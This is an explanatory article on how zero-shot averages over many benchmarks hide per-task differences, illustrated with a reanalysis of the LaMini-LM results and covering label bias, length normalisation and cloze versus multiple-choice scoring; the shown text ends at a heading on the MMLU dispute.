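# Zero-shot averages over many language benchmarks: what one score conceals and how task selection changes model rankings

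## What a zero-shot average is and where the practice comes from

A zero-shot average is the mean of a language model's scores on a set of language tests, which the model takes without being shown any solved examples. Each score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. The individual tests are called *tasks*, and the whole set is called a *suite*. Researchers use the average mainly to compare different models, or versions of one model that differ in their training.

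### The models and the tests

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a likely continuation, which may not be what the user wanted. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022) asked their base model to translate "The dog runs" into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". *Instruction tuning* trains a base model further on tasks written as instructions with answers, so that it tends to translate when asked to.

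A test is *zero-shot* when the prompt contains an instruction and a question but no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made these distinctions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. They conceded that zero-shot testing is in some cases "unfairly hard", since an instruction alone can leave even a person unsure what form the answer should take.

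"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not the training. A model trained on thousands of sentiment questions during instruction tuning can still be tested zero-shot on sentiment. The term *held-out task* is stricter and means a task of a kind that the developers deliberately kept out of the training data.

Most tasks in the older suites are short questions with a few fixed answers. The table gives an example of each of six common kinds. The paraphrase example is invented, and the other five are shortened from samples in Wei and colleagues' paper.

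| Kind of task | Sample question | Options | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | Which season is it in the Northern Hemisphere when that half of the Earth tilts toward the Sun? | fall, winter, spring, summer | summer |
| Sentiment | "This movie is the best Rom Com since Pretty Woman." Did the critic like the movie? | yes, no | yes |
| Paraphrase | "The firm laid off 200 workers on Friday." "On Friday the company cut 200 jobs." Do these mean the same? | yes, no | yes |
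| Natural language inference | A Russian cosmonaut set the record for time in space, 438 days. Does it follow that Russians hold the record? | yes, no | yes |
| Coreference | "Jane knocked on Susan's door, but there was no answer." Who was out? | Jane, Susan | Susan |
| Sentence completion | Caroline never drinks soda. Her friends dare her to drink one, and she wants to win. What happens next? | she refuses to open it, she drinks it in one gulp | she drinks it |

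Fixed answer options make scoring easy. The software can count the option the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer (*log-likelihood scoring*), so nobody has to read what the model writes.

### The task mean and its relatives

If a suite has k tasks and a model's scores on them are s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, then

task mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

The *macro-average*, as many papers call it, gives every task the same weight, whatever its size or subject. The *example-weighted mean*, or micro-average, is the mean over all the questions in the suite, so tasks with more questions count more. The *category mean* averages within each type of task and then across the types, so a type with five datasets counts no more than a type with three.

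The task mean, category mean and example-weighted mean can differ on the same results. Wei and colleagues report zero-shot scores for FLAN, their instruction-tuned model, on five inference datasets, three reading comprehension datasets (questions about a given passage) and four closed-book question-answering datasets (no passage). Each score is an average over several prompt wordings. The task mean of the twelve scores works out to 61.6 and the category mean to 63.4. The example-weighted mean, which weights each score by the number of test questions in its dataset (27,302 in total), works out to 62.1.

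Two reference points help in interpreting any such figure. The *chance level* is the expected score from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The *constant-answer score* is the score from giving the same label to every question, and it can be well above chance when one label is much more common than the others. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports that 68% of the pairs in MRPC, a paraphrase dataset drawn from news stories, are paraphrases, so a program that always answers yes would score about 68%.

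### From GLUE to evaluation harnesses

The habit of ranking language models by their mean score across tasks took hold with GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks. Eight of them involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Developers trained their systems on the tasks' training data and uploaded predictions for the test questions. A website showed the score on each task and ranked the systems by the mean. Wang and colleagues included tasks with little training data to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another.

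GLUE scores rose quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GLUE's successor, reports a GLUE score of 63.7 for the strongest baseline with no multitask learning and no pretraining beyond single words. OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for human non-experts.

SuperGLUE replaced most of GLUE's tasks with harder ones, for a total of eight, and kept the plain mean. It weighted the tasks equally because it lacked "a fair criterion" for any other weighting. The baselines scored well above zero. Giving the most frequent label on every task averaged 47.1, and a simple trained model that averages word vectors scored 44.3. BERT with some extra training reached 71.5, and people an estimated 89.8.

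All of these systems were trained on the tasks before being tested on them. GPT-3 popularised a different procedure, in which the model's weights stay fixed and the task is given entirely in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters this way. Near the start of their paper, they plot aggregate performance over 42 benchmarks, where zero-shot performance rises steadily with model size and few-shot performance rises faster. They warn that the plot "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", but later users of such aggregates have mostly been less careful.

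Zero-shot scores were then used to test instruction tuning. The tuning is meant to make a model follow instructions for tasks it has not been trained on, so the natural test is to give it such a task with no examples. Wei and colleagues tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets, keeping each tested type of task out of the tuning, and the model beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same with T0, a model of 11 billion parameters that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets despite being about 16 times smaller.

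Both of those headline results are counts of datasets won, not averages. (The *mean win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, ranks models using such counts.) Wei and colleagues use an average later in the FLAN work, in the experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, where they plot mean zero-shot accuracy on 13 held-out tasks against model size. Tuning raised the mean for their two largest models and lowered it for those of 8 billion parameters and below, which would have been harder to show with a count of wins against GPT-3.

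Shared software made long suites routine. An *evaluation harness* runs many tasks on many models with common prompts and scoring code. The best known is lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by lm-eval's developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), describes how each research team previously had to reimplement every benchmark, no task was trivial to implement, and small differences in the code changed the scores. To fix this, the harness gives each task a default configuration. Naming the tasks and the version of the code has become a de facto reporting standard, and adding a tenth or fifteenth task takes little more than computing time.

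Many of the datasets in the harness date from the GLUE period and were designed for systems that would first train on a known set of labels. Often there was no official version for prompted models, so the community had to make one up. Biderman and colleagues consider it unclear whether such reuse is valid.

### Why researchers average

*LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) is a fairly typical example of the practice at its height. The team collected 2.58 million instructions with answers written by gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and used them to tune 17 small models of 61 million to 7 billion parameters. They then ran the models zero-shot through lm-eval on fifteen tasks, which cover the six kinds in the table above plus word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning a word has in its context).

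They also wanted to know which parts of their data were useful, so they compared each of six untuned models with eleven versions of it tuned on different data. On fifteen tasks that makes 1,080 scores, too many to take in easily, and the paper prints 72 means instead. For the largest model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the mean was 53.0 before tuning and between 52.8 and 57.6 afterwards, depending on the data. A researcher who has to pick one dataset can use the means to rank the options.

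The other reason to average is to depend less on any single test. In the FLAN experiments, for example, Wei and colleagues trained a variant with dataset names instead of instructions in its prompts, and it beat the full model on natural language inference by 60.2 to 56.2. They trace this largely to CB, a dataset with 56 test questions, on which the variant scored 83.9 and the full model 64.1. Because the mean covers only five datasets, that 19.8-point gap moves it by 4.0 points, which is the entire difference. In a mean over fifteen tasks, the same gap would have moved the result by 1.3 points. Averaging shrinks a real difference on one task just as much as a difference due to chance.

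### Where such averages are in use now

The two best-known public sites for multi-task scores have both wound down. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in the summer of 2023, built on EleutherAI's harness. According to Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, it quickly became the de facto standard for open models. In June 2024 it moved to six harder benchmarks. In March 2025 the Hugging Face user burtenshaw announced its retirement and pointed readers to specialised leaderboards, such as those for vision models and agents. One person complained in reply that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their own models with others. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the leaderboard as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated.

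The other is HELM, a harness with its own leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards available but won't add new evaluations to them.

Leading laboratories had by then largely moved to other tests. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, list the benchmarks used in the papers that introduced four well-known open models. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two staples of the older zero-shot suites, appear only for DeepSeekMoE, from January 2024. The lists for Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both from 2025, include competition mathematics and programming, and the gpt-oss list also includes health questions and a simulated retail-service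 job. The four lists overlap so little that one could hardly compute a common average over them.

Saturation is part of the explanation, since a test no longer separates strong models when they all score around 90%. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told a conference that the industry could turn to tests of agents and tests for particular uses, Fortune reported. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, which covers only open models, reflects some of that shift. Its eleven benchmarks include vision and agent tasks as well as mathematics, coding, knowledge and language.

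Averages over many tasks remain common for small and open models, and for models built for one language. Sassella and colleagues, for example, recently compared an Italian model, EngGPT2-16B-A3B, with fifteen others. They ran most of the tests in lm-eval and combined the results both by score and by rank. On those aggregates, the model placed ahead of four other Italian models and behind Qwen3-8B and GPT-5 nano. But much has changed since 2023. In this comparison, the models wrote out their answers and the software extracted the final one from the text. The suite also included coding, mathematics, long documents and the use of software tools.

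Language-specific leaderboards exist for similar reasons. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), four of the top ten models were multilingual with open weights, and open models trained specifically for Arabic did worse. That may only reflect the Arabic models' age, since the newest family of them dated from October 2024. A June 2026 erratum reports a bug in the first version of the leaderboard, so the exact rankings warrant some caution.

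The remaining use, and the least visible to outsiders, is choosing training data or settings for a base model. Developers need some signal before the model can hold a conversation or carry out a task, and zero-shot scores on simple multiple-choice questions are among the few available. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model trained on a text collection that EleutherAI had assembled, scored 72.4% on an easy science test with one common prompt style and 26.5%, about chance, with another. They write that if the second style had been the convention at the time, they could very plausibly have concluded that the training data was "garbage".

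## What one average conceals: a fifteen-task table examined

The 2023 LaMini paper is useful for examining what an average conceals because Wu and colleagues report every model's score on every task. The models are old now. The largest started from Meta's first LLaMA, and current open models of that size are much better. But people still compute averages the same way, so the arithmetic still applies.

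### The LaMini experiment

The method is *distillation*, in which a small model trains on a large model's answers, here those of gpt-3.5-turbo. About 1.4 million of the 2.58 million instructions came from P3 and FLAN, two collections that recast academic datasets as instructions. Another 50,000 came from the dataset behind Alpaca, a Stanford model. For the rest, Wu and colleagues showed gpt-3.5-turbo three sample instructions at a time and asked for ten or twenty similar ones. For about a quarter of these new instructions, they also supplied topics from a list of 3,500 Wikipedia categories to increase variety. gpt-3.5-turbo then answered all 2.58 million instructions.

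The largest model Wu and colleagues tuned this way is LaMini-LLaMA. They compare it with its base model, LLaMA-7B, and with Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers tuned from the same base model on 52,000 instructions. All three share the same pretraining, so in principle they differ only in tuning.

The prompts probably differed too. On the project's web page, Wu, Waheed and colleagues say they modified lm-eval for their GPT-style models, including LaMini-LLaMA. The modified version puts each question in the wrapper used in training, with one heading for the instruction and another for the response. They mention no such wrapper for plain LLaMA, so part of any difference between the two models' scores may come from the prompt.

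The table lists the three models' scores, sorted by how much LaMini-LLaMA gained or lost against LLaMA. "Accuracy (norm.)" means the software adjusted the probability of each answer option for its length before choosing the most likely one. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the right one.

| Task | What the model must do | Questions | Metric | LLaMA | Alpaca | LaMini-LLaMA | Change from LLaMA |
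| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | judge whether a film review is favourable | 872 | accuracy | 53.0 | 85.8 | 93.6 | +40.6 |
| MultiNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 9,815 | accuracy | 34.4 | 38.8 | 63.8 | +29.4 |
| MultiNLI (mismatched) | the same, on other kinds of text | 9,832 | accuracy | 35.6 | 39.6 | 63.8 | +28.2 |
| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 277 | accuracy | 53.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 | +13.7 |
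| WiC | decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 638 | accuracy | 50.0 | 57.5 | 61.8 | +11.8 |
| MRPC | decide whether two sentences are paraphrases | 408 | accuracy | 68.4 | 74.3 | 76.0 | +7.6 |
| SciQ | answer science questions | 1,000 | accuracy (norm.) | 66.3 | 69.6 | 70.5 | +4.2 |
| RACE | answer exam questions about a passage | 1,045 | accuracy | 39.9 | 42.2 | 44.0 | +4.1 |
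| ARC | answer harder science questions | 1,172 | accuracy (norm.) | 41.4 | 41.8 | 43.2 | +1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | apply elementary science facts | 500 | accuracy (norm.) | 42.4 | 43.2 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| PIQA | choose the workable way to do a physical task | 1,838 | accuracy (norm.) | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.1 | −2.4 |
| WinoGrande | work out whom or what a sentence refers to | 1,267 | accuracy | 67.0 | 65.7 | 63.5 | −3.5 |
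| WSC273 | work out what a pronoun refers to | 273 | accuracy | 80.6 | 77.3 | 76.2 | −4.4 |
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest continuation of a text | 10,042 | accuracy (norm.) | 73.0 | 68.7 | 63.9 | −9.1 |
| ReCoRD | fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story | 10,000 | F1 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 80.8 | −10.6 |
| **Average** | | | | **58.3** | **62.3** | **65.7** | **+7.4** |

The paper reports only the scores and the averages. The last column and every difference, share and partial mean in the LaMini analysis below are calculated from those rounded scores. The reported average is the plain mean of the task scores, although Wu and colleagues label it a "micro-average". LLaMA's fifteen scores add up to 874.3, which divided by 15 gives the reported 58.3.

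### Where the 7.4 points come from

The changes in score on the fifteen tasks add up to 111.8 points. SST accounts for 40.6 of them and the two MultiNLI sets for another 57.6, so three tasks produce 88% of the gain. Scores on the other twelve rose by 1.1 points on average, and on five of those LaMini-LLaMA did worse than the model it started from.

The two MultiNLI rows are hardly separate evidence. They are two test sets for the same dataset, and the second uses kinds of text that are absent from the training set. For each of the three models, the two scores differ by at most 1.2 points, so a plain average over the fifteen rows counts this one ability twice.

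The MultiNLI sets affect the comparison with Alpaca even more. LaMini-LLaMA leads Alpaca by 3.4 points on average, or 51.1 points in total, and 49.2 of those points come from the MultiNLI sets. Over the other thirteen tasks, the lead averages 0.15 points. Wu and colleagues write that LaMini-LLaMA "significantly outperforms" both of the other models, and they credit the instruction dataset. That seems fair for inference questions, but the table gives almost no reason to prefer either tuned model for any other purpose.

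The average also obscures the losses. The two largest are on ReCoRD and HellaSwag, which mainly require judging which words plausibly come next, the task a base model is trained on. Instruction tuning may have weakened that ability somewhat, or the wrapper may have made ordinary passages less like natural text.

The ReCoRD score fell for all 17 models that Wu and colleagues tuned, not just LLaMA. The average rose for 14 of them, so a reader who saw only the averages would miss the decline. Two of the three exceptions are Flan-T5 models, which had already been trained on instructions of this kind.

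### Scores that need no reading

The six largest gains are on the six tasks where the model chooses from a small fixed set of labels, such as yes and no. LLaMA scores 50.0, 53.0 and 53.4 on three of the four tasks with two labels, where chance is 50. On MultiNLI, which has three labels, it scores 34.4 and 35.6, where chance is 33.3.

On the remaining task, MRPC, its respectable-looking 68.4 is about what a program would get by always answering yes. Thirteen of the paper's 35 models score exactly 68.4 on MRPC, including Cerebras-GPT with 111 million parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and LLaMA. The task has 408 questions, so that score corresponds to 279 right answers. T5 with 223 million parameters scores 31.6, which corresponds to the other 129. So many unrelated models are very unlikely to have each got exactly 279 questions right by reading them. Almost certainly, the 13 models answered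 yes every time and T5 answered no every time.

Similarly, 16 of the 35 models score exactly 50.0 on WiC, with 319 of 638 answers right. Random guessing would produce exactly 319 right answers only about 3% of the time, so we would expect about one such score among 35 models. The likely explanation is again that the models gave the same answer to every question, which scores 50.0 because the two possible answers are equally common.

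Always answering yes on MRPC scores 36.8 points higher than always answering no, which adds 2.5 points to the fifteen-task average. LaMini-LLaMA's average is only 2.7 points above that of the tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. When Wu and colleagues tuned the 223-million-parameter T5, its MRPC score rose by 41.9 points, from 31.6 to 73.5. A switch from always answering no to always answering yes would have produced 36.8 of those points.

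A program that guessed at random on SST, RTE, WiC and MultiNLI and always answered yes on MRPC would average 47.5 on the six classification tasks. LLaMA averages 49.1, and the 111-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT averages 50.3. On the nine other tasks, LLaMA, which is about sixty times larger, beats Cerebras-GPT by 23 points. So in this set-up the classification tasks barely measure how good a base model is, yet they supply six of the fifteen scores in its average. They also put LaMini-LLaMA, the tuned version of LLaMA, ahead of the base model, although LLaMA has the higher average on the other nine tasks.

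### What a jump from chance can mean

LaMini-LLaMA averages 71.0 on the same six tasks, so tuning clearly had an effect. It may have taught the model a skill it lacked, such as telling a favourable review from a hostile one. Or the model may already have had the skill, and tuning only taught it to answer in the form the test requires.

With log-likelihood scoring, the second possibility could arise if a base model gave "positive" a probability of 90% after every favourable review and 70% after every hostile one, with the rest going to "negative". The model would choose "positive" every time and score 50% on a balanced test. Yet its probabilities would separate the two kinds of review perfectly, so moving the cut-off from 50% to 80% would raise its score to 100%. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference for one label *label bias*.

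*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a way to correct for it without any training. The method is to give the model a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the review, measure its bias toward either label, and adjust later answers to cancel that bias. On SST with no solved examples, this raised a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters from 57.2 to 71.4, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 71.6 to 75.8. A single solved example in the prompt helped the larger model much more, raising its uncorrected score to 93.3 on average, almost exactly what LaMini-LLaMA reaches after training on 2.58 million instructions.

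GPT-3 could evidently classify film reviews all along, so much of LaMini-LLaMA's 40.6-point gain on SST plausibly also comes from drawing out an ability the model already had. But this is uncertain because LLaMA-7B is far smaller than GPT-3, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached only 67.3 with one solved example.

Newer base models have the same problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zero-shot results on eight classification datasets, with scores averaged over the labels so that a constant answer earns very little. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 30.6 without correction. The simpler correction from 2021 lowered this to 5.7, while one that also allows for label length raised it to 46.7. Calibration can also cause the fault it is meant to remove. On AG News, a news dataset with four topics, the 2021 correction left both Llama 3.1 and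 Mistral 7B with 10.0, the score a constant answer earns when four labels are equally common.

Tuning does not reliably remove label bias either. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports substantial bias in ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters across 279 classification tasks. The bias persisted after instruction tuning and with solved examples in the prompt. A tuned model's score may therefore also understate what the model can do.

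Format also matters when the model has to write out its answer, because a base model may write something that isn't one of the labels, which exact-match scoring marks wrong. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of the benefit of tuning comes from fixing this. Their untuned T5 gave a valid label 27% of the time and scored about 13% on classification tasks that were not in the tuning data. After tuning on one example from each training task, it gave valid labels 97% of the time and scored 43%, about the same as a program that picked at random among the valid labels (42.6%).

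They also replaced the task descriptions in the tuning data with bare lists of the permitted labels. LLaMA-7B scored 4.4% on the classification tasks before tuning, 59.2% after tuning with the full descriptions, and 56.6% after tuning with the lists. The descriptions therefore added less than three points over the lists. But both tuned results are well above random guessing, so the model did more than produce valid labels.

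The problem can even change which of two models looks better. T0 scored 34.0% on these classification tasks, while a lightly tuned model called TK-Instruct scored 44.3%. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to valid labels, T0 scored 51.3% and TK-Instruct 47.1%.

Recent models still fail this way at times. *BenchHub* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), a project that sorts existing test questions by subject and skill, asked models to put the final answer in a box. A later version of the work reports that the project's software at first could not find an answer in 98% of the Korean responses from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, compared with 13% of its English responses. Better extraction rules cut the Korean failures to about 1%.

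This last kind of error cannot affect the LaMini scores on the six classification tasks, because log-likelihood scoring always yields a valid label. Producing valid labels is only enough for a chance-level score on these tasks, so a model that gets 63.8 on MultiNLI must be relating the two sentences in some way. It is unclear whether it learned to do that in pretraining or in tuning.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw much the same distinction for solved examples in a prompt. In *task recognition*, the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces, while in *task learning* the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels. To isolate recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so the model could learn nothing about the right answers from them. Even the smallest GPT-3 model still beat random guessing by about 10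 points, and larger models did no better. To isolate learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. Scores then rose strongly with model size, though more slowly for inference than for sentiment.

Neither experiment is about tuning, but they make it easier to believe that a sentiment score can jump without much learning, and somewhat harder to believe that an inference score can. The LaMini table also suggests that the tuning data taught a good part of the inference skill. The tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters averages 71.1 on the six classification tasks, level with LaMini-LLaMA's 71.0, and is ahead on MultiNLI, with 67.5 and 69.3. If tuning had only brought out what each model already knew, the larger and newer LLaMA would probably have done better. This evidence is weak, though, because Wu and colleagues lacked computing power and gave LLaMA only about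 half as many passes through the data.

To test more directly whether the model learned to judge reviews or only to report its judgement, one could correct the base model for label bias, give it a few solved examples, or count how often it chooses each label. The average doesn't show which happened, because the gain on SST adds 2.7 points to it either way.

### Equal averages, different profiles

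Two models can also have the same average for quite different reasons. GPT-J and LLaMA-7B both average 58.3 in the LaMini paper. GPT-J leads by 21.1 points on SciQ, while LLaMA leads by 6.7 on HellaSwag, 4.8 on ARC and 4.2 on OpenBookQA. (The SciQ figure looks suspicious. LLaMA scores lower on it than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 does, though it is far ahead of that model on the harder science questions in ARC. Something in the test set-up may be to blame.)

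The BenchHub project has a measure for this. If two models have accuracies a₁, …, aₖ and b₁, …, bₖ on k categories of questions, then

profile gap = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

The profile gap uses absolute differences, so a lead in one category can't cancel a deficit in another. The gap is therefore never smaller than the difference between the two models' category averages, and it equals that difference only when one model scores at least as well as the other in every category. If each LaMini task is treated as a category, GPT-J and LLaMA have averages within 0.1 of each other but a profile gap of 3.9.

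The revised BenchHub paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, tested 15 open models on 32,954 English questions. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. The median profile gap was 4.70 across six subjects, 5.02 across three kinds of skill (knowledge, reasoning and value judgements), and 4.49 between questions tied to a particular culture and all others. The largest profile gap across subjects was 8.46.

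Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B are a typical pair. The means and margins in this table are again calculated from the published scores.

| Subject | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-32B | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art and sports | 58.8 | 53.0 | Gemma by 5.8 |
| Culture | 64.5 | 59.6 | Gemma by 4.9 |
| Humanities and social science | 64.3 | 66.9 | Qwen by 2.6 |
| Science | 76.0 | 80.9 | Qwen by 4.9 |
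| Social intelligence | 50.6 | 53.8 | Qwen by 3.2 |
| Technology | 68.3 | 71.3 | Qwen by 3.0 |
| Mean | 63.8 | 64.3 | Qwen by 0.5 |

The profile gap is 4.1, about eight times the difference in the means. The contrast is sharper on questions about particular cultures, where Gemma scores 65.5 and Qwen 54.6. Qwen leads by 3.5 on all other questions. The best model for a travel guide is therefore probably not the best one for science homework, but the means don't show this.

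Chance accounts for some of any profile gap, because random differences don't cancel once their signs are removed. With more than five thousand questions per subject on average, chance should add only around a point, so it can't explain gaps of four or five points. A language model sorted the questions into categories, and it got the subject right about 87% of the time when checked against existing labels. Such errors mix the categories together, which would tend to make the profiles look more alike than they are.

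Breaking an average down by task or subject doesn't fully separate a model's abilities, because a single benchmark can test several at once. In *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), Kim, Shim and colleagues split performance on individual benchmarks into ten abilities by finding the parameters that matter for each ability and disabling them. They argue that benchmark scores often overstate real capability, because a label such as "reasoning" for ARC or "commonsense" for HellaSwag hides the mix of skills the questions require.

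## How each task is turned into a score

Fourteen of the fifteen LaMini scores are accuracies. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, so to compute an accuracy, the evaluator has to decide how to turn those probabilities into an answer. One such decision can change a score by twenty points or more.

### Log-likelihood scoring step by step

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. These products get extremely small, so software adds logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an answer y with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ,

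log P(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative. Values closer to zero mean likelier answers.

Biderman and colleagues set out how lm-eval calculates the sum:

1. It joins the prompt and the answer, leaving off the answer's last token because nothing after it needs predicting.
2. It runs the model once on the joined text, which gives a prediction for the next token at every position.
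3. It keeps the last m predictions, which are the ones for the answer's tokens, and converts the model's raw outputs into log probabilities.
4. It looks up the log probability of each token that the answer really contains and adds these up.

The software repeats this for every option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. A question with four options needs at most four runs of the model, and fewer if some options are only one token long.

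Splitting the prompt and the answer into tokens separately can give different tokens from splitting the joined text. To avoid most such cases, lm-eval moves any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) points out that when two options are almost equally likely, the type of graphics chip can change which one is chosen.

### Adjusting for length and familiarity

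Every extra token lowers the sum (or at best leaves it unchanged), so raw log-likelihoods favour short answers. Biderman and colleagues describe three common corrections. For an answer a,

- *token-length normalisation* uses log P(a|x) / (number of tokens in a)
- *byte-length normalisation* uses log P(a|x) / (number of bytes in a)
- *mutual-information normalisation* uses log P(a|x) − log P(a|null), where "null" is a prompt without the question, such as the bare word "Answer:"

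A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. Models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by bytes keeps the length the same for every model. This version is acc_norm in lm-eval and "accuracy (norm.)" in the LaMini table.

The choice between these corrections can change the selected answer. In this invented example, the question is "Which animal might pollinate a flower at night?" and a model produces the log-likelihoods below. Bold marks the option each method selects.

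| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Raw | Per token | Per byte | Without the question | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a dog | 2 | 5 | **−5.0** | −2.50 | −1.00 | −6.0 | 1.0 |
| a hawkmoth | 3 | 10 | −8.1 | −2.70 | −0.81 | −15.0 | **6.9** |
| a fish from the bottom of the sea | 8 | 33 | −16.0 | **−2.00** | **−0.48** | −18.0 | 2.0 |

The dog has the highest raw sum because it is short and common. The fish scores highest under both length corrections because the words "the sea" are nearly certain after "a fish from the bottom of", and easy tokens like these raise the average. Mutual information measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. The question makes "a hawkmoth" about 1,000 times likelier, the fish about 7 times and the dog less than 3 times, so this method selects the hawkmoth.

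Mutual information isn't always the best choice. Gu and colleagues tested four options (no correction, dividing by tokens, dividing by characters, and mutual information) with 15 base models on ten multiple-choice datasets. Dividing by characters gave all 15 models their highest score on HellaSwag, and mutual information did so on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, the harder science questions listed as ARC in the LaMini table, mutual information was best for ten models and dividing by characters for five. They recommend mutual information where the right answer tends to contain unusual words ("whirlpool bath" where one might expect "bathtub"), and dividing by characters in most other cases.

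By that advice, the LaMini scores on ARC and OpenBookQA use the wrong correction, and the base models might have done better with the other one. But a higher score doesn't prove that a method is more valid. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, dividing by characters slightly raised some models' scores only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no". Gu and colleagues therefore use no correction there. They also use none on WinoGrande, where the software puts each candidate into the sentence and compares the probability of the words that follow. Those words are the same for both candidates, so their length can't affect the comparison.

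### Showing or hiding the options

In the hawkmoth example the model never saw the list of options. That is the *cloze formulation*, one of three in common use.

| Formulation | What the prompt contains | What the software compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloze | the question | the probabilities of the answer texts |
| Multiple-choice | the question and the options, labelled A, B, C and so on | the probabilities of the letters |
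| Hybrid | the question and the options | the probabilities of the answer texts |

The cloze formulation is closest to what a base model does in training. But the model can't compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. The multiple-choice formulation solves both problems and largely removes the need to correct for length, since every answer is one letter. However, it requires the model to link each letter to the option next to it, which small base models often can't do.

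Brown and colleagues used the cloze formulation when they tested GPT-3 on ARC. MMLU, a test with questions from 57 school and university subjects, came with lettered options. Biderman and colleagues compared the two formulations on both tests, without solved examples in the prompt. Random guessing would score about 25% in every case.

| Base model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, multiple-choice |
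| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, GPT-NeoX-20B's score falls from 38.0 to 26.6 when the answer options are labeled with letters, while Mistral-7B's rises from 50.1 to 72.4. The 95% margins of error on these scores are about three points, so chance can't explain either change. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the format.

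Only two of the five models, GPT-NeoX and Falcon, swap places, and both are at chance once the options have letters. But an average depends on the size of the gaps, and Mistral's lead over GPT-NeoX grows from 12.1 points to 45.8. In a mean over fifteen tasks, changing the formulation of this one task would add 2.2 points to Mistral's lead.

Gu and colleagues found the same split among their 15 base models, which they tested with five solved examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above it with the cloze formulation. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 69.0 with the cloze formulation and 93.7 with letters. They also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who looked only at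 the multiple-choice score would have seen no progress during that first period, although the model was learning the subject matter.

### The MMLU dispute and what followed

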